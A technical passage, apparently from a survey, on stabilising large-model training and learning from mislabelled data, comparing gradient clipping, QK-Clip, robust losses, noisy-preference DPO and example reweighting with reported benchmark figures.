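On a larger model with 10 billion parameters, AdaGC's advantage over global clipping depends on the small constant that Adam adds to √v. After 350 billion tokens, AdaGC reportedly scored 2.48 percentage points higher than global clipping with an extremely small constant, which makes spikes more likely. Global clipping with a larger constant scored 28.09%, almost the same as AdaGC's 28.19%. After a trillion tokens, it scored 34.52% and AdaGC scored 34.73%.

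SPAM clips each parameter's gradient separately. If g² is more than 5,000 times v, SPAM treats the gradient as a spike and reduces it to √(5,000·v), about 71 times its typical size. An outlier of 100 in the earlier example would only shrink to about 71. SPAM therefore also resets m and v to zero every 500 steps, which erases the outlier's remaining influence on them, and then raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps.

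To check that the spikes were harmful, Huang and colleagues first set the affected gradients to zero in a 60-million-parameter model, and the model improved. They then compared SPAM with Adam plus ordinary norm clipping, tuning the learning rate for each. SPAM lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, from 33.33 to 30.46 at 60 million parameters and from 15.22 to 14.66 at a billion. The reduction in loss was smaller for the larger model, at 0.04 compared with 0.09. The largest run used only 11.6 billion tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain in a full-scale run.

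Newer methods use spectral clipping, which limits how strongly a matrix acts in any one direction rather than limiting its overall size. *CAST* (2026) counts how often the gradient norm, measured before clipping, exceeded twice its recent median. Over 4,500 steps, this happened once with CAST, 6 times with AdaGC and 75 times with ZClip. CAST also had the lowest average validation loss. *Musec* (2026) applies spectral clipping to Muon's running sum, which added almost no computing time in tests on small models.

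### Limits inside the network

Instability can also start in the attention layers, where a network compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of other tokens. The resulting scores, called logits, determine how much attention each token gets. When the Kimi team trained a 53-billion-parameter model with plain Muon, the largest logits exceeded 1,000. Logits that large usually lead to loss spikes, according to their report.

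Their remedy, QK-Clip, rescales weights after each update. If the largest logit S in an attention head (one of several parallel parts of a layer) exceeds 100, the method multiplies both the query and key weights of that head by √(100/S). For S = 400, this halves both sets of weights and reduces the largest logit to 100 for the same inputs. (Kimi K2's attention design requires a slightly different split between queries and keys.) Heads with smaller logits stay unchanged. In the full run, the largest logits quickly reached 100 and fell to a lower, stable range after about 30% of training. The team reports no loss spike in 15.5 trillion tokens.

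DeepSeek traced its loss spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, where a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. It clamped some of the values inside these subnetworks to between −10 and 10. It also had the router use slightly older parameters for a while after a spike, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer changed in sync. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either technique works.

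QK-Clip and clamping limit values that the network computes from its inputs, regardless of which examples produced them. Neither method limits an example's total influence on the weights.

### One document in a large batch

A model can still learn from a bad document during a stable run. DeepSeek's larger model used batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, or about 23,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens. In a batch that size, one sequence with a gradient norm of 1,000 would add at most about 0.04 to the norm of the batch gradient. That increase would rarely trigger clipping at a threshold of 1.0, or ZClip in the example with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.05. It might exceed AdaGC's tighter limits, but AdaGC would then shrink the other sequences' contributions by the same factor. In the *OPEN-1B* run, clipping was inactive on 99.84% of steady-state steps, so it did not reduce any document's influence on those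 steps.

*Reactive Optimizers* (2026) illustrates the difference between keeping training stable and protecting it from bad data. An automated agent adjusted the optimiser of an image classifier during training, without being told that four stretches of the data consisted of random images and labels. The first two stretches reduced test accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points, about as much as they did with fixed optimisers. The agent tried clipping after the first stretch, and later added a rule that holds back batches with an unusually high loss. Such a rule can catch random data, but not poisoned text that the model predicts easily.

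### Missing comparisons and discarded branches

The reports on the largest runs include no full-scale comparison in which only the stabilising method changed. QK-Clip may have prevented spikes in Kimi K2's training, which had a smooth loss curve, but the data, architecture or other settings could also be responsible. The team's smaller experiments show that logits explode under plain Muon and that QK-Clip does not harm the loss, but they do not show how many spikes the full run would have had without QK-Clip. DeepSeek's response to a spike combines a short rollback with the change to the router, but a rollback alone can sometimes be enough.

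Published loss curves can also leave out failures. In the *K2-Horizon* run, 69% of the spike episodes in the first phase and 35% in the second occurred on branches that the developers later discarded by going back to a checkpoint, so a curve of the surviving branch would not show them. Developers whose runs failed altogether have even less reason to publish, so a method that appears in several successful reports may also have been used in failed runs that nobody reported.

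## Experiments with wrong labels and robust losses

Wrong labels are easier to study than loss spikes because researchers can take a data set with reliable labels, flip some at random and train the same small network several times, changing only the loss. Most of these experiments use symmetric label noise, in which every label has the same probability η of switching to another class chosen at random. The test labels stay clean, so test accuracy measures how much the wrong labels have harmed the model. Menon and colleagues ran such experiments to test whether gradient clipping makes a classifier robust to wrong labels, and concluded that in general it does not. Their argument starts with linear classifiers.

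### Why clipping can leave a linear classifier guessing

A binary linear classifier gives an input x the score θ·x and predicts the class from its sign. With labels y of +1 or −1, the margin z = y·(θ·x) is positive when the prediction matches the label. The standard loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)). Its slope with respect to z is −(1 − q), where q is the probability the model assigns to the label.

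For inputs of length 1, per-example clipping at a threshold C makes this loss a straight line wherever q is below 1 − C, as in Huber's loss. The loss stays convex because its slope never decreases as z grows. But a convex loss that slopes downwards at z = 0 must rise without limit as z becomes more negative. Clipping therefore makes the loss rise more slowly but doesn't bound it, and the loss can still be enormous if a model is very confident about an example whose label someone has flipped.

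Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, constructed a data set that exploits this. Its four examples all have the correct label +1. One is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. The parameters θ = (1, 0) classify all four correctly. Long and Servedio considered smooth convex losses that fall towards zero as the margin grows. They proved that for any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and ½, there is a γ for which the linear classifier with the lowest loss on the noisy labels misclassifies both examples at (γ, −γ). Its accuracy on the clean data is then 50%, the same as random guessing.

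Suppose that γ = 0.01 and that 10% of the labels are flipped. The three examples near the origin have a first coordinate of only 0.01, so θ₁ would have to be in the hundreds to classify them confidently. That would give the flipped copies of (1, 0) a very large loss, so θ₁ stays small and the three examples near the origin mostly determine θ₂. Raising θ₂ increases the score of (0.01, 0.05) five times as fast as it lowers the score of each example at (0.01, −0.01), and training ends up misclassifying the pair at (0.01, −0.01). The logistic loss has its minimum at about θ = (2.3, 18.8). With per-example clipping at 0.5, training settles at about (3.1, 18.7). Both solutions give the pair a score of roughly −0.16.

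Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the linear model causes the failure here, not the convex loss. A model that could score each input separately would give all of them about +2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90%, and would classify them all correctly. Mansour and colleagues prove that decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers trained with the same kinds of loss learn the best predictor on this data at any noise level.

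Their analysis assumes that the training data contain every input with its right and wrong labels in the true proportions, but an image in a real training set usually has only one label. A neural network flexible enough that Long and Servedio's construction does not apply to it can also memorise that label when it is wrong, so neither result predicts how clipping will affect a deep network.

### Clipping only the logarithm

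Deep classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability that the softmax gives to the label. The derivative of the logarithm is 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Menon and colleagues cap this factor at a number τ and leave the softmax alone. The resulting loss, which they call partially Huberised, is

−log p if p > 1/τ, and 1 + log τ − τp otherwise.

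The loss is at most 1 + log τ, which is about 1.69 for τ = 2 and 3.30 for τ = 10, so a flipped copy of (1, 0) has a bounded loss however large θ₁ becomes. The loss is redescending and no longer convex in the score.

Menon and colleagues tested linear classifiers on a blurred version of Long and Servedio's data, with 1,000 training examples and 45% of the labels flipped. Over 500 trials, classifiers trained with the partial Huber loss often classified the clean test data almost perfectly, while those trained with the logistic loss or its clipped version did badly. The paper gives the clipped version's cap on the slope as 1. The slope of the logistic loss never gets that steep, so these two losses should have been identical, and the experiment provides little separate evidence about clipping.

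The partial Huber loss was also robust to extreme inputs. In a one-parameter problem with 10,000 ordinary examples, Menon and colleagues added 50 outliers about 200 times as far from zero as a typical input. The outliers moved the best θ from infinity to about 0 for the logistic and Huber-style losses, but barely changed it for the partial Huber loss. Per-example clipping should also help here, as it does with extreme inputs in linear regression.

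### Tolerating errors and learning hard examples

All the losses in this family depend only on p, so an example's gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to p. The size of that derivative is the weight the loss gives the example. For cross-entropy, the weight is 1/p. Mean absolute error, which equals 2 − 2p for a softmax classifier, gives every example a weight of 2, or 1 if the loss is halved.

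Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a family of losses between these two,

(1 − pᵃ)/a, with a between 0 and 1.

The weight is p^(a−1). The loss becomes cross-entropy as a approaches 0, and it is mean absolute error up to a constant factor at a = 1.

The weight alone can be misleading, because the gradient of p also depends on p. When the label's score rises slightly, p rises by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the weight by p(1 − p) gives the size of the example's gradient with respect to that score. The table compares a well-fitted example (p = 0.9) with a badly fitted one (p = 0.01).

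| Loss | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.01 | Pull at p = 0.9 | Pull at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.11 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.990 |
| Mean absolute error (halved) | 1 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, a = 0.7 | 1.03 | 3.98 | 0.093 | 0.039 |
| Partial Huber, τ = 2 | 1.11 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Partial Huber, τ = 10 | 1.11 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.099 |

Under cross-entropy, the badly fitted example produces a gradient about ten times as large as the well-fitted one does. Mean absolute error reduces the badly fitted example's gradient to a hundredth of its size under cross-entropy. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right and the network hasn't learnt the example yet, the network learns very little from it.

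At the start of training, a network with 100 classes gives each label a probability of about 0.01, so it fits nearly every example badly. Under mean absolute error, the first classes to improve then influence the updates more than the rest, which can remain poorly fitted. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on the clean CIFAR-100 photographs with cross-entropy and with mean absolute error. Cross-entropy reached a test accuracy of 39.92% after 7 epochs, while mean absolute error reached at most 38.29% in 2,000 epochs. They used Adam, which largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size, so small gradients alone are unlikely to explain the delay.

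Other methods combine existing losses. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes symmetric cross-entropy as a weighted average of cross-entropy and a loss equivalent to mean absolute error. The cross-entropy part still lets hard examples, including those with wrong labels, strongly influence the gradient updates.

### The symmetry condition

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values for the k possible labels of an input add up to the same constant A, whatever the model predicts. Mean absolute error is symmetric, with A = 2k − 2, but cross-entropy is not, because its sum grows without limit as the predicted probability of any class approaches zero.

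Let L be the loss for the correct label. Symmetric noise leaves the label alone with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks one of the k − 1 wrong labels, whose losses add up to A − L. The average noisy loss is therefore

(1 − η)·L + η·(A − L)/(k − 1) = ηA/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1))·L.

The first term on the right is constant, and the second is a positive multiple of the clean loss when η is below (k − 1)/k, so the noisy and clean losses have the same minimizer. With ten classes, this holds for any noise rate below 90%. For mean absolute error with 60% of labels flipped, the noisy loss is 1.2 + L/3, so the noise flattens the loss without moving its minimum.

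The guarantee is weaker when errors are uneven. If some classes attract more errors than others, Ghosh and colleagues require that some model achieve zero clean loss and that each label be more likely to stay correct than to become any particular wrong label. If the error rate varies between inputs but the wrong labels are evenly distributed, the model that minimizes the noisy loss can have a higher clean loss than the best model. With ten classes and error rates of up to 60%, its clean loss can be at most three times as high.

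Even in the symmetric case, the theorem only describes where the minimum is. It doesn't guarantee that training finds it or that the resulting classifier is any good. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) examines the "unhinged" loss 1 − z, which is symmetric and linear in the margin z. When the length of θ is limited, the θ that minimizes this loss points towards the average of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Suppose a quarter of the data is at (1, 0), a quarter at about (0.05, 1) and half at (0.05, −0.1), all with the label +1. The average is about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the last group a score of −0.006. The classifier is therefore wrong on half the data even without noise, but it still meets the definition of robustness because noise makes it no worse.

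Long and Servedio add that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, but their example still limits the guarantees that are possible for a convex symmetric loss. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) finds that a multi-class version of the unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and meets some mild conditions. The paper therefore constructs non-convex symmetric losses as well, including one based on generalised cross-entropy, and reports promising results for them.

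### Results with randomly flipped labels

Menon and colleagues compared these losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using ResNet-50. The table gives the mean test accuracy (%) over three runs for clean labels and for labels flipped with probability 20% or 60%. The linear loss is mean absolute error up to constants.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
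|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.4 | 72.4 | 40.6 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 11.4 |
| Cross-entropy with batch clipping | 88.3 | 68.7 | 44.2 | 28.8 | 20.6 | 9.0 |
| Linear in p | 91.3 | 88.2 | 69.3 | 12.1 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 91.7 | 88.4 | 60.0 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 29.9 |
| Partial Huber | 91.6 | 88.6 | 72.2 | 66.2 | 56.2 | 18.5 |

Changing the loss helped far more than clipping. On CIFAR-10 with 60% of labels flipped, the partial Huber loss beat cross-entropy by almost 32 percentage points, while batch clipping beat it by less than four. The gain from clipping is uncertain because the clipped result has a standard error of 2.1 points. With 20% of labels flipped, clipping lowered accuracy.

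The comparison puts clipping at a disadvantage, however. Menon and colleagues used a single threshold of 0.1, low enough to reduce accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 from 66.6% to 28.8%. With plain SGD, a threshold this low shortens many steps, and a higher learning rate or threshold might have recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also clipped the gradient of each batch as a whole, which is not equivalent to any change in the loss function. They caution that their theorem describes the worst case for linear models, and that deep networks are unlikely to fail that badly.

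The linear loss can perform poorly in practice despite the guarantee about its minimum. It did well on CIFAR-10 but reached only 12.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100. On MNIST with 60% of labels flipped, it scored 9.6%, about the same as guessing, although the theorem covers that noise rate.

No loss was best on both data sets. On CIFAR-100, generalised cross-entropy beat the partial Huber loss at every noise level, by more than 11 points at 60% noise. Menon and colleagues chose τ from 2 and 10 for each data set by validation accuracy at 60% noise, but they fixed the exponent of generalised cross-entropy at 0.7. Tuning that exponent might have improved its results on CIFAR-10.

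### A moving cap and human mistakes

Like a fixed clipping threshold, a fixed τ cannot suit all of training. Early on, a low cap slows learning without separating clean examples from mislabelled ones. Later, clean examples might have p = 0.9 and mislabelled ones p = 0.01. Their weights under cross-entropy are then 1.11 and 100, a ratio of 90. Capping the weights at τ = 10 reduces this ratio to 9, and capping them at τ = 2 reduces it to 1.8.

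*Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that adjusts τ at every step to hold this ratio at a preset value. Since nobody knows which labels are wrong, the method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the examples' cross-entropy losses. It treats the distribution with the lower mean as clean and the other as mislabelled, and uses them to estimate the ratio of the two groups' average weights. It then searches for the τ that gives the preset ratio. Rare but correct examples also have high losses, so the method can treat them as mislabelled.

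Ye and colleagues give an upper bound of log τ/(1 − ηk/(k − 1)) on how much symmetric noise can raise the clean loss at the minimum. For ten classes (k = 10), τ = 2 and 60% noise (η = 0.6), the bound is 2.08, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.69. At 20% noise, the bound is 0.89. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from its experiments.

These experiments include naturally occurring label errors. Human annotators made the errors in one version of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. WebVision's images come from web searches, with each search term used as the label. Ye and colleagues used its first 50 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean test or validation data.

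| Loss | CIFAR-10, human labels | CIFAR-100, human labels | WebVision, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 64.4 | 54.6 | 68.5 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 81.3 | 56.6 | 58.2 |
| Partial Huber, fixed τ | 79.8 | 34.7 | 65.4 |
| Cross-entropy with optimised clipping | 81.5 | 59.9 | 70.3 |

Both older robust losses beat cross-entropy by a wide margin on CIFAR-10, but both did worse than cross-entropy on WebVision, and the partial Huber loss was almost 20 points worse on CIFAR-100. Optimised clipping was the only method in the table to beat cross-entropy on all three data sets, although its lead on WebVision was less than two points and the paper reports no spread between runs for that data set.

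Artificial label errors that favour particular wrong classes caused similar problems. On CIFAR-10 with these errors, cross-entropy reached 76.2% accuracy, generalised cross-entropy 59.9%, the partial Huber loss 59.0% and optimised clipping 81.5%. Scores near 60% would be consistent with networks failing to learn roughly four of the ten classes. A loss that gives small gradients to badly fitted examples could produce this result if the errors made some classes harder to learn than others.

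Part of the benefit of optimised clipping may come from tightening the cap over time. On CIFAR-10 with human labels, a cap that tightened on a preset schedule reached 82.2% accuracy, slightly more than the optimised cap. But with 80% of labels flipped at random, the scheduled cap reached only 21.3%, compared with 43.8% for the optimised one.

The gaps also depend on how well the researchers train the baseline. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of labels flipped, cross-entropy reached 49.7% accuracy in Menon and colleagues' experiments and 64.8% in Ye and colleagues'. The partial Huber loss reached 56.2% and 54.1%, so it beat cross-entropy in the first set but trailed it by more than ten points in the second. Ye and colleagues average accuracy over the last ten epochs of training, when a network has had the most time to memorise wrong labels. Stopping cross-entropy earlier might therefore narrow its gap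 to the robust losses.

### Noisy preferences in language models

The preference labels used to train language models can also be wrong. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, and the label records which answer an annotator preferred. Let m be a constant times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. DPO minimises log(1 + e^(−m)), the logistic loss again. The weight of a pair is 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives to the recorded preference. If the model confidently ranks a pair correctly but the label is reversed, the pair therefore gets close to the maximum weight of 1.

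If annotators reverse a known share η of labels at random, there are two simple ways to allow for it. Label smoothing mixes the losses for the two possible labels in the proportions 1 − η and η. This changes the weight to 1 − q − η, so a pair stops pulling when q reaches 1 − η, and training reverses direction beyond that point. The other option is to correct the loss so that random reversals cancel out on average. Natarajan and colleagues published a general correction for two-class losses in 2013, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied it to DPO in 2024. The corrected loss works out as

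log(1 + e^(−m)) − ηm/(1 − 2η).

This loss, averaged over correct and reversed labels, equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. The three versions give these weights for η = 0.2.

| Loss | q = 0.99 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| DPO with label smoothing | −0.19 | 0.79 |
| Corrected DPO | 0.34 | 1.32 |

The correction adds the same amount, η/(1 − 2η), to every weight. A badly fitted pair now has about four times the weight of a well-fitted one instead of 99 times, so the correction makes the pairs' influence more even, although it reduces none of the weights. The corrected loss is convex in m but has no lower bound, so Long and Servedio's theorem about losses that fall towards zero does not apply to it.

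The cancellation needs many labels, however, and a preference data set may contain only one for each pair. A large model can fit a reversed label individually, and under the corrected loss the pair's weight never falls below 0.33, so training keeps pushing the model towards that label however well it already fits. Label smoothing avoids this, but still gives the largest weight to the pairs that the model fits worst. A redescending loss such as 1 − q would reduce the weight at q = 0.01 from 0.99 to about 0.01. It would also reduce the weight of a correct label for a preference that the model has not learnt yet, as mean absolute error did with correct labels on CIFAR-100.

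Wrong labels are also usually harder to identify in preference data than in photographs of cats and dogs. DPO already assumes that people sometimes choose the answer they usually like less, and that this happens more often when the two answers are close. If four annotators in ten prefer the second answer, the two answers may be almost equally good, or the first may be clearly better and some of the annotators careless. A single label per pair is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Both corrections assume that labels are reversed at a constant rate.

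## Experiments with reweighting and removing examples

A robust loss weights each example by how well the model fits its label. Other methods compare examples with one another or with a small set of examples known to be correct.

### Dropping the highest losses

The simplest method is to train a model on all the data, drop a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest loss, retrain on the rest, and repeat. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, rescore every example in each round, so a dropped example can return. In the five-reading example, the first fit is the mean of all five readings, 10.8, and the second fit is 1.0 because it leaves out the reading of 50.

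Trimming fails in the earlier regression with a bad example at x = 100. The first fit passes almost exactly through that example, so trimming drops a good example instead.

Shen and Sanghavi's theorem excludes this case because it applies only when the outputs alone are wrong and the inputs vary enough in every direction. For linear models, if enough examples are clean and the method keeps a smaller share of the examples than the clean share, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from an error due to ordinary noise. This error may not vanish with more data, and in simulations with large noise it stopped falling as the sample grew.

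For deep networks, the method relies on networks being more accurate on clean examples than on mislabelled ones early in training. In the first four rounds on CIFAR-10, Shen and Sanghavi therefore stopped training early, before the network could memorise the wrong labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Systematic" means that all mislabelled examples from a class have the same wrong label.

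| Wrong labels | Trained on everything | Trimmed | Trained on clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | 86.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| 30%, random | 73.6 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| 50%, random | 64.7 | 82.5 | 89.3 |
| 70%, random | 49.6 | 64.7 | 85.8 |
| 40%, systematic | 62.0 | 81.0 | 90.1 |

These gains are large, but Shen and Sanghavi used the true noise rate to decide how much to drop, keeping a share of the examples five percentage points below the clean share. A bad guess at that rate can make trimming worse than not trimming. On a small subset of MNIST with 70% of labels wrong, keeping only 15% of the examples gave an accuracy of 68.0%, compared with 80.9% without trimming.

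### Two networks that select for each other

A network that selects its own training examples by their small loss can reinforce its mistakes, because a mislabeled example has a small loss once the network has fitted it, and so stays in the selection. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks that start from different random parameters. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them. Both networks keep every example at first, then drop a growing share that reaches the noise rate after ten epochs.

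Han and colleagues compared co-teaching with ordinary training and with a version of MentorNet, an earlier method in which a single classifier trains on the examples where its own loss is small. With "paired" noise, all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. The figures are test accuracy in per cent.

| Data and noise | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
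| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 76.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% paired | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 45% paired | 32.0 | 31.6 | 34.8 |

With random noise, most of the gain comes from selecting small-loss examples, and the second network adds two or three points. The second network matters much more for paired noise on CIFAR-10, where wrong labels form a pattern that a single network can easily learn. These figures average the last ten of 200 epochs. On MNIST, the accuracy of ordinary training peaked earlier and then declined as the network memorised wrong labels, so stopping it early might narrow the gap.

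Co-teaching is also sensitive to the share of examples it drops. On MNIST with 45% paired noise, it reached 87.6% accuracy when it dropped 45% of each batch, 97.9% when it dropped 56%, and 69.5% when it dropped 68%. The best of these results came from dropping more examples than were mislabeled. Han and colleagues suggest estimating the noise rate from validation data if it is unknown. They offer no theoretical guarantee.

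### Weights from a trusted set

Neither method can distinguish mislabeled examples from hard ones, since both kinds of example can have a high loss. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) uses a small set of trusted examples to separate them. At each step, the method computes the example weights that would reduce the loss on this set fastest.

Suppose the examples in a batch have gradients g₁, …, gₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ. The step is

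θ_new = θ − η · (w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ).

Let v be the gradient of the average loss on the trusted set. A small step changes that loss by approximately v · (θ_new − θ), which equals

−η · (w₁(v·g₁) + … + wₙ(v·gₙ)).

Raising an example's weight wᵢ therefore reduces the trusted loss at a rate proportional to v·gᵢ, the dot product of the trusted gradient and the example's gradient. Ren and colleagues set each weight to this dot product, replace negative values with zero and rescale the weights to sum to 1.

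The earlier batch has three gradients of (1, 0) and an outlier of (0, 100). If the trusted gradient is (1, −0.1), the agreements are 1, 1, 1 and −10, so the outlier gets no weight, each ordinary example gets one third, and the weighted gradient is (1, 0). But if the trusted gradient is (1, 0.1), the outlier's agreement is +10 and its weight is 10/13, or about 0.77. The weighted gradient is then (0.23, 76.9), which is further from the ordinary gradients than the plain mean of (0.75, 25).

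This happens even though the outlier's gradient is 84 degrees from the trusted one, because the agreement grows with the gradient's length. If per-example clipping first shortened the outlier's gradient to (0, 1), the outlier's weight would be only about 0.03. Learned weights control direction better than length, and clipping does the reverse.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped at random. Ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy, and learned example weights reached 86.9% with 1,000 trusted images. However, random weights reached 86.1% without a trusted set. They suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser by making it harder for the network to memorise individual labels. The result on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the learned weights identify wrong labels.

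In a harder test, 40% of the labels were changed to a single class. Training with random weights then reached only 69.5% accuracy, while learned weights reached 86.7% using ten trusted images per class. Stopping ordinary training early and fine-tuning on the same trusted images gave 85.2%, so the trusted data accounts for much of the improvement. The method had a clearer lead on CIFAR-100, where it reached 59.3% and the best alternative reached 55.8%. Training with the method takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

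### Harmful examples as outlying gradients

A trained model can also help to identify bad examples after the fact. An influence function estimates how removing example j would change the loss on a chosen set of examples. Apart from sign and scale, the estimate is

v·H⁻¹gⱼ,

where v is the total gradient over the chosen set and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Without H⁻¹, this is the agreement that Ren and colleagues use. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it is impractical for large networks.

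In *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (2025, first posted in 2024), Chhabra, Li and colleagues avoid inverting H. Since v and H are the same for every training example, only gⱼ distinguishes harmful examples from helpful ones. They reason that, for a trained model, harmful examples are a minority, and hypothesise that an outlier detector can find them from their gradients alone. Their method computes each example's gradient (usually for the last layer only), removes the most outlying examples and retrains the model. One version uses an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that become separated after few splits. Two simpler versions remove the examples with the longest gradients, measured by the sum of absolute entries (L1) or the usual norm (L2).

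The hypothesis is plausible for mislabeled examples but does not follow from the formula. Under the formula, harmful gradients lie on one side of a plane and helpful ones on the other, but an outlier detector flags unusual gradients on both sides, including those of rare examples needed for training.

In a small experiment by Chhabra and colleagues, more accurate outlier detection did not produce a better model. They flipped 20 of 250 labels in a two-class problem. The L1 and L2 versions classified 98% of the examples correctly as outliers or not, compared with 96% for the isolation forest and 92% for flagging nothing. Yet removing the examples flagged by L1 or L2 and retraining reduced test accuracy from 90% to 87%, while removing those flagged by the isolation forest raised it to 96%. The test set had only 100 points.

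The main image experiments used labels from human annotators and always removed 5% of the examples. The next table gives mean test accuracy (%) over five runs. The "best rival" column shows the highest result in each row from eight other methods for finding bad examples.

| Data | Wrong labels | No removal | Best rival | Isolation forest | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9% | 90.9 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
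| CIFAR-10, one annotator | 17% | 89.2 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-10, worst annotator | 40% | 82.3 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 57.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 61.4 |

Removing examples helped in every row, by up to four points. The choice of method mattered much less, since the best gradient version beat the best rival by at most 0.6 points and no version was best throughout. When 40% of the labels are wrong, removing 5% of the examples would still leave about 37% of the remaining labels wrong, even with perfect detection.

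Chhabra and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in four text-classification tasks, then fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa (355 million parameters) on the 70% of examples that each method rated best. The isolation forest gave the best results on three tasks and roughly tied for first on the fourth. They also used Llama-2-13B (13 billion parameters) to test whether the method could identify which of ten task types a prompt belonged to. It scored perfectly, but it had a separate detector for each type, trained on that type's examples. This shows that gradients carry information about the task, but it doesn't show that the method can find harmful examples in a model of that size.

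### The opposite policy

Some methods give more weight to badly fitted examples. Boosting trains each new classifier with extra emphasis on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and hard-example mining selects the examples with the highest losses. These methods often aim to help a rare group that an average loss would neglect. Ren and colleagues point out that this contradicts the usual advice for wrong labels, which is to give badly fitted examples less weight, and that data can be both noisy and unbalanced.

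Tilted losses include both policies. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, replace the average loss over N examples, f₁ to f_N, with

(1/t) · log[(e^(t·f₁) + … + e^(t·f_N))/N].

The gradient is a weighted average of the per-example gradients, with weights proportional to e^(t·f), where t is the tilt and f is the example's loss. A positive t gives more weight to high-loss examples, and a negative t gives more weight to low-loss ones. As t approaches zero, the gradient approaches the ordinary average. For the cross-entropy −log p, a tilt of −0.7 has the same minimisers as the generalised cross-entropy of Zhang and Sabuncu with a = 0.7, since both maximise the average of p^0.7.

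Suppose a model estimates a single number from eight correct values of 0, a correct value of 4 from a rare group, and a 10 that is a typing error. The loss is half the squared error. The table shows the estimate that minimizes the loss with and without the 10, and each estimate's largest error on a correct value.

| Tilt t | Estimate without the 10 | Largest error | Estimate with the 10 | Largest error |
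|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.23 | 3.77 | 0.24 | 3.76 |
| 0 | 0.44 | 3.56 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 2.41 | 4.80 | 4.80 |

Without the typing error, a tilt of 1 reduces the largest error from 3.56 to 2.41, as intended. With the typing error, the same tilt increases it from 2.60 to 4.80, because the mistyped 10 fits worse than the rare 4 and so gets the extra weight. At the final estimate, the 10 has 48% of the total weight and the 4 has almost none.

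A negative tilt nearly eliminates the effect of the typing error but also gives little weight to the rare value. It can also make the loss non-convex, so at t = −1 training can settle near 0, 4 or 10, depending on where it starts. Li and colleagues extend tilting to groups of examples, which allows a negative tilt within each group and a positive one between groups. This requires knowing the groups, and it works poorly if most of a small group's labels are wrong.

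### When weights stop mattering

Even correct example weights may have little effect on a network that can fit all its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but their effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 epochs. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on test images about as often as networks with different random initializations.

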